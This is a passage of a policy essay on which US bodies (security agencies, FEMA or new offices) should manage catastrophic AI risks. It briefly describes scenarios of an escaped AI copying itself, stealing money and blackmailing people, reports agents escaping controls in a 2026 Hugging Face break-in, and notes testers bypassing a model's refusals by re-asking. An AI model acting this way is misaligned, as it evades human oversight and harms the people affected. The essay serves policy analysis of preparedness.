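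These proposals are only partly an argument for security agencies, even though they are framed in terms of national security. Wasil and colleagues modelled their proposed emergency office on the White House's pandemic office and wanted AI included in the National Preparedness System, which belongs to Homeland Security and FEMA. But they thought the government might have to move the most dangerous research into a national laboratory, with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies responsible for its security.

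### Opponents who change their methods

Unlike a flood, an attacker studies the defences. For example, companies that make DNA to order screen requests for known dangerous sequences, but in the biological scenario described by Wasil and colleagues, an AI model helps people design biological agents that don't resemble anything on the list. A plan that relied on the list would fail, and the authorities would have a better chance of stopping the attack if someone had been watching the people involved.

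Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that an attacker on a power or water system has to find only one overlooked flaw, while the defenders have to find and fix them all. Some of these systems run for years without security updates because nobody can switch them off. A critic of open models quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

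This is a good reason to have intelligence analysts detect threats and police investigate them, but a much weaker reason to put security agencies in charge of relief, because relief work is much the same whatever method the attacker used.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system on the loose might behave a lot like an enemy, which partly answers the objection that people who look for enemies will miss accidents. They compare such a system to North Korea, which has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. The system might steal money in the same way, copy itself to scattered data centres and blackmail people who got in its way. Investigators who have spent years following North Korean hackers would know how to begin tracking it.

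That answer works for an escaped agent, but not for a grid agent that trips a power line by mistake. It also doesn't fit another kind of lost control that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, in which companies and armies hand decisions to AI systems one after another, each time for a sensible reason, until they depend on the systems too much to switch them off. That scenario has no adversary for an intelligence agency to find. Their paper's models for preventing accidents are double-walled chemical tanks, reactor control rods and biosafety levels, which all come from safety engineering.

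### Secret knowledge and the tests that use it

The argument from secrecy is easier to check because the US government has been acting on it since 2024. That April, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, began trying to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

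The NNSA developed a list of warning signs from a year of tests. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear matters into harmless and worrying ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) explains that a company might want help with this because a researcher with a legitimate question and someone who wants to build a bomb can sound similar.

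The NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' chats, so they couldn't simply share their data. Anthropic found working within these limits harder than the technical work. They tested the classifier on artificial conversations instead. The NNSA supplied example prompts, Anthropic generated more than 300 test cases from them, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had judged them correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the classifier was 96% accurate but could still flag innocent conversations.

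The classifier was 96% accurate on 300 artificial prompts, which means it made about a dozen mistakes. That is a decent start, but such prompts can't settle how well it catches would-be bomb-makers, who are extremely rare among Claude's users and have every reason to disguise their questions. Anthropic also used the classifier on real conversations and reported that early data suggested it worked well there too. The company planned to share the approach with other developers through an industry body.

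Less is public about biology and chemistry. Under a 2024 agreement between the Commerce and Energy departments, CAISI and the national laboratories have used classified data to evaluate how much models could help with chemical and biological weapons. CSET recommends continuing this work but gives no results. The public has a score for a nuclear filter but knows very little about how dangerous any of the tested models would be without a filter.

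The tests support the claim that some judgements need people with clearances, but they don't show that a security agency has to be in charge. Most of the NNSA's scientists and engineers maintain warheads rather than work in counterintelligence, and the NNSA contributed what it knew while Anthropic kept the model and built the classifier. Some bills in Congress would give its parent, the Energy Department, a larger role.

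Another objection is that security clearances shrink an already small pool of technical staff. Hendrycks and colleagues report that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and that many of the other researchers would struggle to get a clearance. Supporters can reply that no single organization needs all the expertise, since when the NNSA and Anthropic worked together, the NNSA brought the weapons experts and Anthropic brought the AI engineers. That reply is fair as long as companies cooperate, but a government investigating a company that refused to help would need its own AI engineers, and a security agency would have to recruit them from the small group who could pass the vetting.

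### Denying the means when recovery is impossible

Emergency managers plan for recovery, but some AI disasters might not allow any. Nobody can recall model weights once they are public, and an engineered pathogen spreads by itself. Wasil and colleagues therefore wanted preparation for stolen or published weights to focus mostly on prevention. Preventing a deliberate attack mostly means stopping particular people from getting what they need to carry it out.

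Governments already do this with weapons of mass destruction, and Hendrycks and colleagues want them to extend the method to AI. They start from a difference between states and terrorists. A state can usually be deterred, because it has a great deal to lose from retaliation. A terrorist group is less predictable, so governments have to limit what it can do rather than what it wants to do. The paper would deny it three things:

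- *Chips.* Governments would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that identified the chips and their buyer, inspectors would check that the chips were where they were supposed to be, and the chips themselves could report their location and shut down if smuggled.
- *Weights.* Companies would vet their staff and limit access to the weights of their most powerful models. Countries would agree never to publish the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist.
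- *Dangerous uses.* Models would refuse requests that help terrorists, and companies would check customers' identities, so that a working virologist could get answers that an anonymous account could not. Governments would have to test these safeguards.

Chips matter most in this scheme because they are physical objects that inspectors can count. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used for a model and its score on standard tests. They would restrict only technology that helps attackers more than defenders, which they think includes hacking and biology. Security agencies wouldn't run all the controls, since chip licensing would build on the Commerce Department's export-control bureau.

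Denying access to a capability can work only while it is scarce, and other developers keep releasing it in open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run without the developer's safeguards. If open models match the best closed ones soon after release, guarding the closed ones delays access only briefly.

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. Its earlier estimate, from October 2025, was three months. The gap is somewhat longer for hacking. In October 2026, GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as good at hacking as the closed models had been six or seven months before, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

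Britain's AI Security Institute came to a similar figure by a different method. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. In the simulated attack, it got as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so open models were catching up.

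These results are limited because the simulated networks had no active defenders, and because the comparison doesn't show whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. CAISI also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it was released, but still well behind the strongest closed American models.

Even so, a model several months behind can do real damage. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Safeguards were little obstacle in AISI's tests, where testers got past refusals from the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4-Pro by asking again.

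Chip controls have the same problem. In Epoch AI's data, the open Chinese model Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with less than a tenth of the estimated training computation. Epoch calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative, and both scores have wide margins of error. Computing power can still predict performance very well among models of the same period, even though the amount needed to reach any given level keeps falling. Epoch also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading ones within a year. A group that only wanted last year's abilities might not have to smuggle any chips, though it would still need many to run a large model at scale.

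Some security agencies seem to have reached the same conclusion. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to prepare for faster AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in a newsletter on the website Lawfare, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer believe governments can keep powerful hacking tools from malicious people, and he agrees.

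Supporters of denial can reasonably reply that a delay is useful. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses. The delay helps only if someone uses it, and most of the fixing falls to software companies, hospitals and utilities. Some of them will want open models for the job, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July. American policy doesn't manage the gap very well, because the government's voluntary review covers certain closed models but leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web.

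The other reply is that denial is more promising for biological weapons than for hacking. AISI's figures are about hacking, where a capable model and a computer may be all an attacker needs. Making a pathogen also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. Much of the promise, though, comes from controlling the materials. If dangerous biological skills spread through open models as quickly as general ability has, restricting access to the models would still delay attackers by only months.

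### Powers that already exist

In the runaway-research scenario, Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt development, secure the weights and assemble AI and security experts within 48 hours. Security agencies look well suited to this, since they already have powers of search and arrest and are used to acting on incomplete information.

Within the United States, though, this is the weakest of the five claims. Those powers generally depend on a suspected crime, the NSA's label is not binding, and Colgan and colleagues found no quick, lawful way for American officials to cut a data centre's power. Congress could create the missing powers, but it could just as easily give them to a regulator or an emergency agency, so the argument does not favour security agencies in particular.

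CSET accepts part of the security view but would still give the lead to another kind of body. It wants the NSA to help protect model weights, yet it considers Homeland Security, the parent of both FEMA and CISA, the natural leader in preparing for emergencies from misuse or loss of control. It cites the department's experience in emergency preparedness and in coordinating critical industries, which would matter if one failure set off others.

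Security agencies have a much stronger claim to manage AI risk abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that if one country raced to build an AI system powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that fear of sabotage would discourage the race. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would begin with spying, then secretly damage the model's training, then launch cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and in the extreme case bomb the data centre. Only intelligence services and armed forces could do these things. Such actions could also start a war by mistake, so Hendrycks and colleagues ask governments to make clear in advance how they would respond at each stage.

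### Theft by foreign states

A foreign government that steals a model's weights gets the product of an enormous investment and can remove the safeguards. Wasil and colleagues want intelligence agencies to discover planned thefts before they happen, for instance by intercepting the thieves' communications. CSET proposes that the NSA and CAISI work with companies on stronger protection. It warns that defending even some models against a capable state could take years, because companies have to guard the weights while huge numbers of strangers use the models.

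Supporters of the security view disagree about how secure AI models should be. Wasil and colleagues suggest keeping the most dangerous models in data centres with no outside connection, guarded by staff with clearances. Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible to stop a superpower from stealing models. They say the attempt would drive away foreign researchers and slow the country's own progress, so they would aim to stop terrorists and disloyal insiders instead. The short lag between leading models and open ones gives their position some support, because a rival that can match today's model within months gains less by stealing it. The rival gains more if the stolen model is far ahead of anything public, or if the theft also reveals how to build the next one.

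Whichever standard a government chooses, it needs people who know how foreign hackers and spies work. Security agencies have this knowledge and, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, seldom share it with private companies. A disaster agency has no way to notice when a foreign intelligence service recruits an engineer, so security agencies are the clear choice for this part of the work. However, they have to act before the model weights are stolen, because afterward, as Wasil and colleagues concede, a government would have few options.

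## The case for all-hazards emergency management

Supporters of the all-hazards view argue that disaster agencies already know how to do most of the work that remains once a pathogen is spreading or the grid is down. An AI system could do harm in more ways than anyone can list, but the harm would reach most people in a few familiar forms: power cuts, illness, phone outages or food shortages. A government that can handle these problems is partly prepared even for an AI disaster that nobody predicted.

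### Many causes, few consequences

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which the research organisation RAND produced for Homeland Security and FEMA, treats AI mainly as something that worsens other dangers, including nuclear war, pandemics and infrastructure failures. It describes AI as fundamentally different from asteroids and volcanoes because AI has no physical effect of its own. In one of its examples, attackers send households fake offers of cheap electricity so that demand jumps at the busiest hour and the grid fails, causing a blackout that relief crews could treat like any other. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) similarly names cyberattacks and the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons among the existing risks that AI aggravates.

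Money spent on common needs is also useful whichever disaster comes. A county that buys generators for hurricane season can run them after a cyberattack, and they are worth having even if AI never causes a disaster. By contrast, a filter that catches questions about nuclear weapons doesn't help in a flood. This flexibility matters more for AI than for earthquakes, because nobody knows how likely the various AI disasters are.

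Accidents strengthen the case because there is no enemy for security agencies to catch. Willis and colleagues give the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in one day in 2012 because of a glitch in its new high-speed trading software.

Supporters also point out that the people who would have to cope with a catastrophe already belong to the emergency system. Criswell (2023), in *FEMA Administrator Deanne Criswell's Remarks to the National Emergency Management Association*, reminded state officials of the Chinese balloon that drifted across the country that year. None of them had a page in their plans for spy balloons, she said, but state, local and tribal governments still took part in decisions about where it might come down.

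Criswell, then head of FEMA, also described how the agency had prepared for a possible cyberattack linked to Russia's war in Ukraine. FEMA worked alongside CISA and led the consequence management. Criswell said the agency's expertise was in dealing with the fallout from cyberattacks, not in ending them. Its planners had to change some habits because they could not follow an attack on a map as they would a hurricane, and it was not obvious when response would end and recovery begin.

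### Three disasters compared

The table lists what the authorities would need in three hypothetical emergencies, to show how far those needs overlap. In the first, a group uses an AI model to engineer a contagious disease. In the second, another group uses one to hack a regional grid and cut the power for a week. In the third, an AI agent escapes its operator and disrupts the computers of several hundred hospitals and utilities.

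| Need | Outbreak | Grid attack | Runaway agent | Specific to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A command centre to coordinate agencies | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Warnings and reliable public information | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Extra hospital capacity | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Deliveries of food, water and medicine | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Checks on people who depend on care | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Emergency money for households and local government | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
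| Backup power | | Yes | Yes | |
| Backup communications | | Yes | Yes | |
| Restoring computers from offline copies | | Yes | Yes | |
| A criminal investigation | Yes | Yes | | |
| Disease testing and contact tracing | Yes | | | |
| Vaccines, treatments and protective equipment | Yes | | | |
| Repairing and restarting the grid | | Yes | | |
| Cutting off the attackers' access to an AI model | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
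| Finding every running copy of the agent | | | Yes | Yes |
| Shutting down the copies and cancelling their credentials | | | Yes | Yes |
| Working out why the agent behaved as it did | | | Yes | Yes |

Of the 17 needs, six appear in all three disasters and only four are specific to AI. Even for the runaway agent, the least familiar of the three, nine of the twelve needs are ordinary. Federal planning already covers several of these ordinary needs. FEMA's plan for long power outages includes logistics, communications, work with private companies and the restoration of electricity.

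The count depends on how one divides the tasks, and some tasks matter more than others. If nobody can find and shut down the copies of the agent, hospitals will keep losing their systems as fast as engineers restore them, and relief could go on indefinitely. The overlap therefore strongly supports putting the all-hazards system in charge of relief, but does little to support having it stop the event.

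### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Congress put a version of this reasoning into law in December 2022 with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. *Senate Report 117-254* describes an earlier draft that would have created an interagency committee. The final Act instead gave the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the FEMA administrator.

In the U.S. Code, a global catastrophic risk is the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk is the potential for human extinction. The Act's examples of threats include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and sudden changes to the climate. The examples don't name AI, but they include "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies, so the definition covers both misuse and accidents.

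The Act created three main duties:

- *Assessment.* The Secretary and the administrator coordinate a study of these risks with officials from more than a dozen other parts of government, including the FBI, the Defense Department, the health department, NASA and the head of NIST. The Secretary must report to Congress on the likelihood and possible consequences of catastrophe over the next 30 years.
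- *Planning.* The Secretary must add an annex to each of the federal government's interagency operational plans, with a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs in a catastrophic incident.
- *Testing.* Within a year of the annex, FEMA must lead an exercise to test the strategy. A report to Congress follows within another year.

The Director of National Intelligence, who now chairs the Super Intelligence Force, is not on the list of partners, although the Secretary and the administrator may add others. In 2022 Congress treated catastrophic technology as a matter for disaster planners, with help from security agencies. By late 2026 the White House's approach was close to the reverse.

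The planning duty is the Act's clearest example of all-hazards thinking, because its assumptions are all about damage and the cause hardly matters to the plan. Planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed at once, possibly including energy, communications, health care and water. According to the U.S. Code, they must also assume that the disaster has badly affected state and local governments or left them largely unable to function, and that the armed forces are too busy fighting, or otherwise unable, to give much help.

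These assumptions also pose a problem for the all-hazards view. Much of its appeal comes from relying on local responders who already know their communities, but the Act requires planners to prepare for a disaster in which those responders can't do their jobs.

The assessment is the only one of the three duties with a clear public result. RAND published its study in October 2024, about ten months after the Secretary's first report to Congress was due. The study was meant to inform FEMA's response to the Act and does not necessarily represent the department's official position. The Act sets no deadline for the annex, and the deadlines for the exercise and the final report start only once the annex exists, so the department would miss no deadline if it never finished the annex.

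After the first report, the law also requires a new assessment only every ten years, so the next is due in December 2033. That interval may suit volcanoes, but a ten-year-old assessment of AI would be nearly useless. The Act gives the Secretary no new powers beyond coordinating this work, so even an alarming assessment would not authorize Homeland Security to give orders to AI companies.

### RAND's treatment of AI

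Willis and colleagues found much thinner evidence on AI than on most of the other dangers. They could give an average interval between supereruptions, about 15,000 years, but declined to give any probability for AI. They called the AI risk "deeply uncertain", meaning that experts can't agree on how the danger works, how likely it is or how to value the outcomes. They reported surveys in which the median AI researcher put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome at 5% in both 2016 and 2022, but treated the figures as a record of opinion within the field.

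They saw no compelling evidence that AI systems could take power from humans within 30 years and described such scenarios as thought experiments. They wrote this before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which agents escaped their controls, though the incident fell far short of a takeover.

Their judgement about recovery matters most for deciding who should manage AI risk. For each danger, they looked for ways to make it less likely, interrupt it, reduce its severity, and respond and recover. They listed measures in all four categories for pandemics, asteroids and nuclear war. For AI, they left severity blank and marked response and recovery as not applicable, because AI might lead to catastrophe in too many undefined ways for them to review how society would recover.

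That seems to count heavily against FEMA as the agency to manage AI risk, and it came from a study FEMA helped commission. But Willis and colleagues also concluded that resilience, government capacity and civil defence would help with "many—possibly all" of the dangers they studied. They recommended a mix of measures, favouring those that deal with several dangers at once because these also offer some protection against surprises.

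The two findings are hard to reconcile. If AI mostly amplifies pandemics, wars and infrastructure failures, as Willis and colleagues say, then plans for recovering from those disasters also cover recovery from a large share of AI disasters. Planners can prepare for a blackout without knowing what will cause it. "Not applicable" makes more sense for an AI takeover or human extinction, where the outcome itself is unknown or irreversible.

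RAND's later work on AI has also focused on prevention. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 American experts to find the most promising ways to make an AI catastrophe less likely.

### Global Shield and the wider all-hazards movement

Some advocates, including the organisation Global Shield, want governments to apply the all-hazards approach to every threat to civilisation. Global Shield's co-founder, Rumtin Sepasspour, previously worked in the department that supports Australia's prime minister. In *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk*, a 2023 report for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Sepasspour argues that governments usually deal with these threats one at a time and so miss measures that would help with several of them.

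Sepasspour divides the measures into two groups. *Overarching policy* addresses all the catastrophic risks together, for instance through a national assessment, a common warning system or a single plan for response and recovery. *Cross-cutting policy* works through an existing field that affects many of the risks, such as health care, infrastructure or foreign policy. Examples include a health ministry stocking more hospital supplies or a foreign ministry setting up a crisis line with a rival power.

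In *A new “all-hazards” approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats*, Sepasspour (2023) also argues that nuclear weapons, climate change, pandemics and advanced technologies share drivers such as geopolitical competition and economic growth. If so, governments could reduce several dangers by acting on one driver. For example, an agreement that eased competition between two powers might make both a nuclear war and a reckless AI race less likely.

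An all-hazards approach could also attract more political attention. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there’s a problem* observes that policymakers tend to neglect issues that are complex, emerging, technical or chronic, and that global catastrophic risk is all four. A minister with no time for supervolcanoes might still consider a plan that covers volcanoes, pandemics and AI together. The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* names AI, along with climate change, as a key factor in possible global catastrophes and judges current governance poorly equipped for the worst cases.

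These arguments are sensible, but they rest more on logic than on measured results. They also support changes well beyond a bigger role for disaster agencies. FEMA doesn't conduct foreign policy or ease rivalries between great powers. Sepasspour's programme would need an office close to the head of government that could direct many departments, with emergency managers as one part of it.

### Resilience as a strategy

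Two well-known works on AI policy make a broader case for resilience without proposing that an emergency agency take charge.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that dangerous AI capabilities spread and that strict controls also block good uses. It therefore proposes that society reduce the harm a given AI capability does at a given level of spread, as a complement to controls on development.

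They sort the possible measures into those that avoid a harmful use, those that defend against it and those that remedy its effects. A government might avoid an AI-assisted attack on a water company by making punishment more certain, and defend against one by getting the company to fix flaws in its software. It might remedy the effects with stored water and backup pumps, the only one of the three approaches that looks much like disaster relief.

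In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) reach a similar conclusion from a different premise. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies, partly because a world that depends on a few models is fragile. They prefer defences close to the point of harm. For example, an AI model asked to write a persuasive email usually can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. An email provider has a better chance, because it can see who sent the message, how many copies went out and where the links lead.

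Their premise about time is open to doubt. They write mostly about how quickly organisations adopt AI, so rapid progress in laboratories doesn't refute them by itself. But criminals can adopt a new hacking tool without waiting for regulators or committees, and a hospital that replaces its software slowly gets little benefit from gradual change elsewhere in the economy.

Both works strengthen the case for resilience, but neither settles who should be in charge of it. Software companies, email providers, banks and hospitals would do most of the work. A government could accept everything in both works and still give the lead to a cybersecurity agency or a regulator, with FEMA supplying only generators and water.

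### Objections and replies

Emergency managers also work before disasters happen, so the criticism that they arrive after the harm is partly unfair. Mitigation and preparedness are two of the four phases of their work, and a hospital that practises working on paper reduces the harm from a cyberattack before it happens. Criswell argued that planning for cyberattacks mattered so much because it might sometimes be too late to prevent them. Still, nothing in the normal work of emergency managers would stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

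Emergency managers also know little about AI. Supporters can answer that FEMA gets most of its science from other agencies. Ellison and Salinas describe in *Shrinking or abolishing FEMA is a grave risk to US national security* how FEMA turns climate and hazard data from NASA, the weather agency and the Geological Survey into risk assessments and emergency plans. It could do the same with test results from CAISI.

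Borrowing expertise works best, however, when the specialists understand the hazard well. Akash Wasil, in Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, recommends pandemic planning as a model for AI but points out that scientists understand biological agents much better than advanced AI systems. The AI threats are also more varied, ranging from bioterrorism to systems that escape control. An AI tester would give a planner a vaguer answer about how an escaped agent would behave than a geologist would give about volcanic ash.

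A harder problem is that FEMA can't inspect an AI model, delay its release or order a company to switch it off. In nuclear power, one federal agency licenses the reactors and FEMA reviews the emergency plans of the communities around them. Supporters might cite this as a precedent, but it depends on having a regulator. The United States currently has no binding federal rules for AI models before release, so FEMA would have no equivalent regulator to work with.

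Finally, some outcomes allow no recovery. Stored food would not help after human extinction, and relief agencies might not be able to operate if people permanently lost control of powerful AI systems. Supporters can reply that most catastrophes would fall well short of this, and that preparation affects how bad they get, since an engineered disease kills fewer people if hospitals have tests and protective equipment in the first week. That is a good argument for outbreaks and blackouts, but it doesn't apply to irreversible outcomes, and a government that took those seriously would need another body to prevent them.

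### FEMA's condition in 2025 and 2026

The all-hazards view also assumes that the emergency system can take on more work, which is doubtful in the United States. On the fourth day of his second term, in January 2025, President Trump called for the dissolution of FEMA in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). He set up a review council under the secretaries of homeland security and defence, and in March the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, told a cabinet meeting that the government would eliminate the agency.

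Ellison and Salinas, defending FEMA that spring, reported that the administration had begun cutting staff and had slowed or stopped some payments to disaster victims. It had also cancelled a programme worth about $5 billion that helped communities strengthen buildings and infrastructure before disasters. A federal court in Massachusetts later ruled the cancellation unlawful. The programme had paid for work that would also help in an AI emergency, such as making power grids sturdier.

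FEMA was busy even before the cuts. By Ellison and Salinas's count, it had responded to 639 fires, floods and storms since 2020, compared with 295 in its first decade. Shortages in its main disaster fund restricted spending for several months in 2023 and 2024. The *Legislative Update* (2026) from NEMA, the association of state emergency managers, shows that the states feared another round of "Immediate Needs Funding", in which FEMA holds back money for longer-term rebuilding so it can keep paying for urgent relief.

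The administration also turned against the all-hazards approach. An executive order of 18 March 2025, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, gave the national security adviser 180 days to review the government's critical infrastructure policies and recommend changes, including a "shift from an all-hazards approach to a risk-informed approach". The order also called for a similar shift in preparedness and response policy, and for a national risk register. It did not change any of these policies directly or explain what "risk-informed" planning would leave out. NHMA's *Agency and White House Updates*, written for people who work on reducing natural hazards, predicted fewer federal planning requirements and more state and local ones.

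Many members of Congress favour the opposite course. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *FEMA Act of 2025* (2025) would give FEMA the mission of protecting the country from "all hazards, including natural disasters and manmade disasters". It would also take the agency out of Homeland Security and have it report directly to the president (Claims Journal, *Canceled FEMA Review Council Vote Leaves Flood Insurance Reforms in Limbo*, 2026). The committee approved the bill 57 to 3 in September 2025, but it was still awaiting a full House vote after the review council finished its work in May 2026 (Cogent Strategies, *The Most Significant Federal Disaster Overhaul in Decades Is Coming*).

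According to KPMG's *Navigating the FEMA Review Council Final Report* (2026), the council wants states, localities, tribes and territories to lead on disasters. It would keep FEMA, but only for standards, coordination and support in catastrophes. It would also keep the national public warning system, the federal disaster medical teams and the urban search and rescue teams, which meet several of the needs that an outbreak, a grid attack and a runaway agent have in common. The federal government would therefore still be involved in responding to a catastrophic AI event.

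Smaller AI incidents, and most of the preparation for large ones, would fall to the states. The National Association of Counties thinks that small, rural and poorly funded counties face the greatest risk if the states don't build enough capacity to replace what FEMA gives up. The council would at least keep the main federal grant that helps pay for local emergency managers, although Ellison and Salinas point out that the grant had not grown for years.

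## The case for dividing the work or building a new body

The third view is that neither security agencies nor emergency managers should have the whole job. Security agencies can catch a spy inside an AI company but can do little for a hospital without power, while emergency managers can send the hospital a generator but can't work out why a model misbehaved. Some supporters of this view would divide the work among existing bodies and have one of them coordinate it, and others would build a new office for the work that nobody does now. Most of their designs are clear about who leads but vaguer about what the leader could order a company to do, and several don't settle who acts in the first hours.

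### Dividing the work by phase

President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 39 in June 1995, two months after the Oklahoma City bombing. It confirmed the Justice Department, acting through the FBI, as the lead agency for terrorism inside the United States. It also required FEMA's director to make sure the federal disaster plan could handle an attack on a large population, including one with weapons of mass destruction. The plans for carrying out the directive divided the work by phase, with the FBI leading crisis management and FEMA leading consequence management.

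In the first hours, it was clear to everyone that an FBI commander was in charge. But this division of work suited events with a clear aftermath, such as a siege or a bombing. The anthrax letters of 2001 didn't fit, because the first sign of the crime was a sick man in a Florida hospital, and the doctors treating him were also producing the investigators' first evidence.

President Bush dropped the division in Homeland Security Presidential Directive 5 (HSPD-5), which he issued on 28 February 2003, the day before FEMA joined the new Department of Homeland Security. Under the directive, the federal government "treats crisis management and consequence management as a single, integrated function". The directive justifies this only briefly, on the grounds that all levels of government should be able to work together under one national approach. The new department probably mattered as much as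 that reasoning, since Congress had just put much of the country's prevention and relief work under one secretary.

The merger under HSPD-5 was limited to coordination. The Secretary of Homeland Security became the main federal official for domestic incidents and coordinates the federal response if any one of four conditions applies: another department asks for help, overwhelmed state and local authorities ask for it, more than one federal department becomes substantially involved, or the president orders the Secretary to coordinate. The Attorney General kept the lead on criminal investigations of terrorism, and the other departments kept their legal powers.

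A runaway agent that disrupted hospitals and utilities would meet the third condition within hours, so the Secretary would formally take charge of coordination, but he couldn't order a cloud company to switch anything off. The case for merging the two functions is also stronger for such an agent than for most terrorist attacks, because the two teams would need each other's information. Engineers restoring a hospital's computers need to know whether the agent is still in the network, and the people hunting the agent need the logs on those computers, which a hasty restoration could wipe.

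### A civil hub with security partners

Other designs start earlier, when somebody discovers that a model can do something dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* divides the people involved into finders, coordinators and defenders. Finders are the company staff, government testers and independent researchers who first notice the ability. A coordinator receives their reports, decides which are urgent and sends them to defenders, the agencies and companies that can act on them.

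In the federation's example, a company finds that its new model can discover and exploit software flaws on its own. The company tells the coordinator, who passes the report to CISA. CISA confirms that the model can find certain flaws in older systems, then arranges for the developer and infrastructure companies to use the model to find and fix those flaws. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before news of the ability gets out.

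The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, would be the coordinator. Congress would require developers to report on any model trained with more than 100 trillion trillion calculations. The Federation of American Scientists expected most early reports to come from five to ten companies and estimated a starting cost of $8 million a year for between 100 and 1,000 reports. Separate working groups, each led by one agency, would handle chemical weapons, biological weapons, hacking, nuclear and radiological weapons (led by the nuclear weapons agency), manipulation, and loss of control. If a danger threatened hundreds or thousands of lives, responsibility would pass to the president and the National Security Council.

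Parts of this proposal are out of date. The federation chose the export-control office largely because companies already had to report to it under the Biden order that Trump revoked. Tests of the most advanced models gave no immediate cause for concern at the time, so the federation proposed a small "fire alarm" that the government could expand once the evidence became firmer. The case for expanding it looks much stronger after the July break-in at Hugging Face.

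Parts of the design now exist, but in separate departments. The Treasury runs a clearinghouse for software flaws, and a Pentagon official is building a channel for incident reports. Neither can force an AI developer to report a dangerous ability, and no agency clearly leads on loss of control.

CSET would also have a civil office, either CAISI or the export-control office, receive sensitive reports and pass them on. If testers found that a model had become much better at hacking, for example, the report might go to Homeland Security, which could keep it safe and use the model for defence. Employees could use a secure line to report a company that broke its safety commitments. CSET also raises the possibility of an AI version of the information-sharing centres through which companies in other industries warn one another of cyberattacks.

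CSET acknowledges that Homeland Security, its choice to lead emergency preparation, would need to learn more about AI. So would the departments responsible for each type of infrastructure, such as the Energy Department for electricity. Until they did, an official handling an incident would depend on scientists in another department to explain what was happening. CSET kept its proposals modest, and most don't need new regulation, but they don't give anyone the power to stop a model.

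CNAS would make CAISI, the testing centre, the lead agency for AI risks across the government. It wants the government to be able to find out what new models can do, change the rules quickly when a danger appears, and respond to incidents. A working group led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council would coordinate policy and plan for different scenarios. Companies would continue to share information voluntarily, while officials prepared a plan to make sharing and testing compulsory if that failed.

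CNAS would also have the government review each serious incident and learn from it, which would begin to fill the gap in accident investigation. There is a precedent in aviation, where the National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air crashes separately from both the regulator and the police.

The US government has since given intelligence officials more authority over AI. The centre still runs the tests but doesn't have the lead role CNAS wanted for it.

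All three designs rely heavily on companies to cooperate once something has gone wrong. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require more of them. A government agency would coordinate emergency containment where appropriate, then investigate the cause, with legal authority to obtain information and extensive access to the model. If an agent tripped a power line and its developer refused to discuss it, the agency could compel the developer to provide information. However, the regime would cover only the most advanced models, so an agent built on an older model could black out a region and still fall outside it.

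### Proposals in Congress

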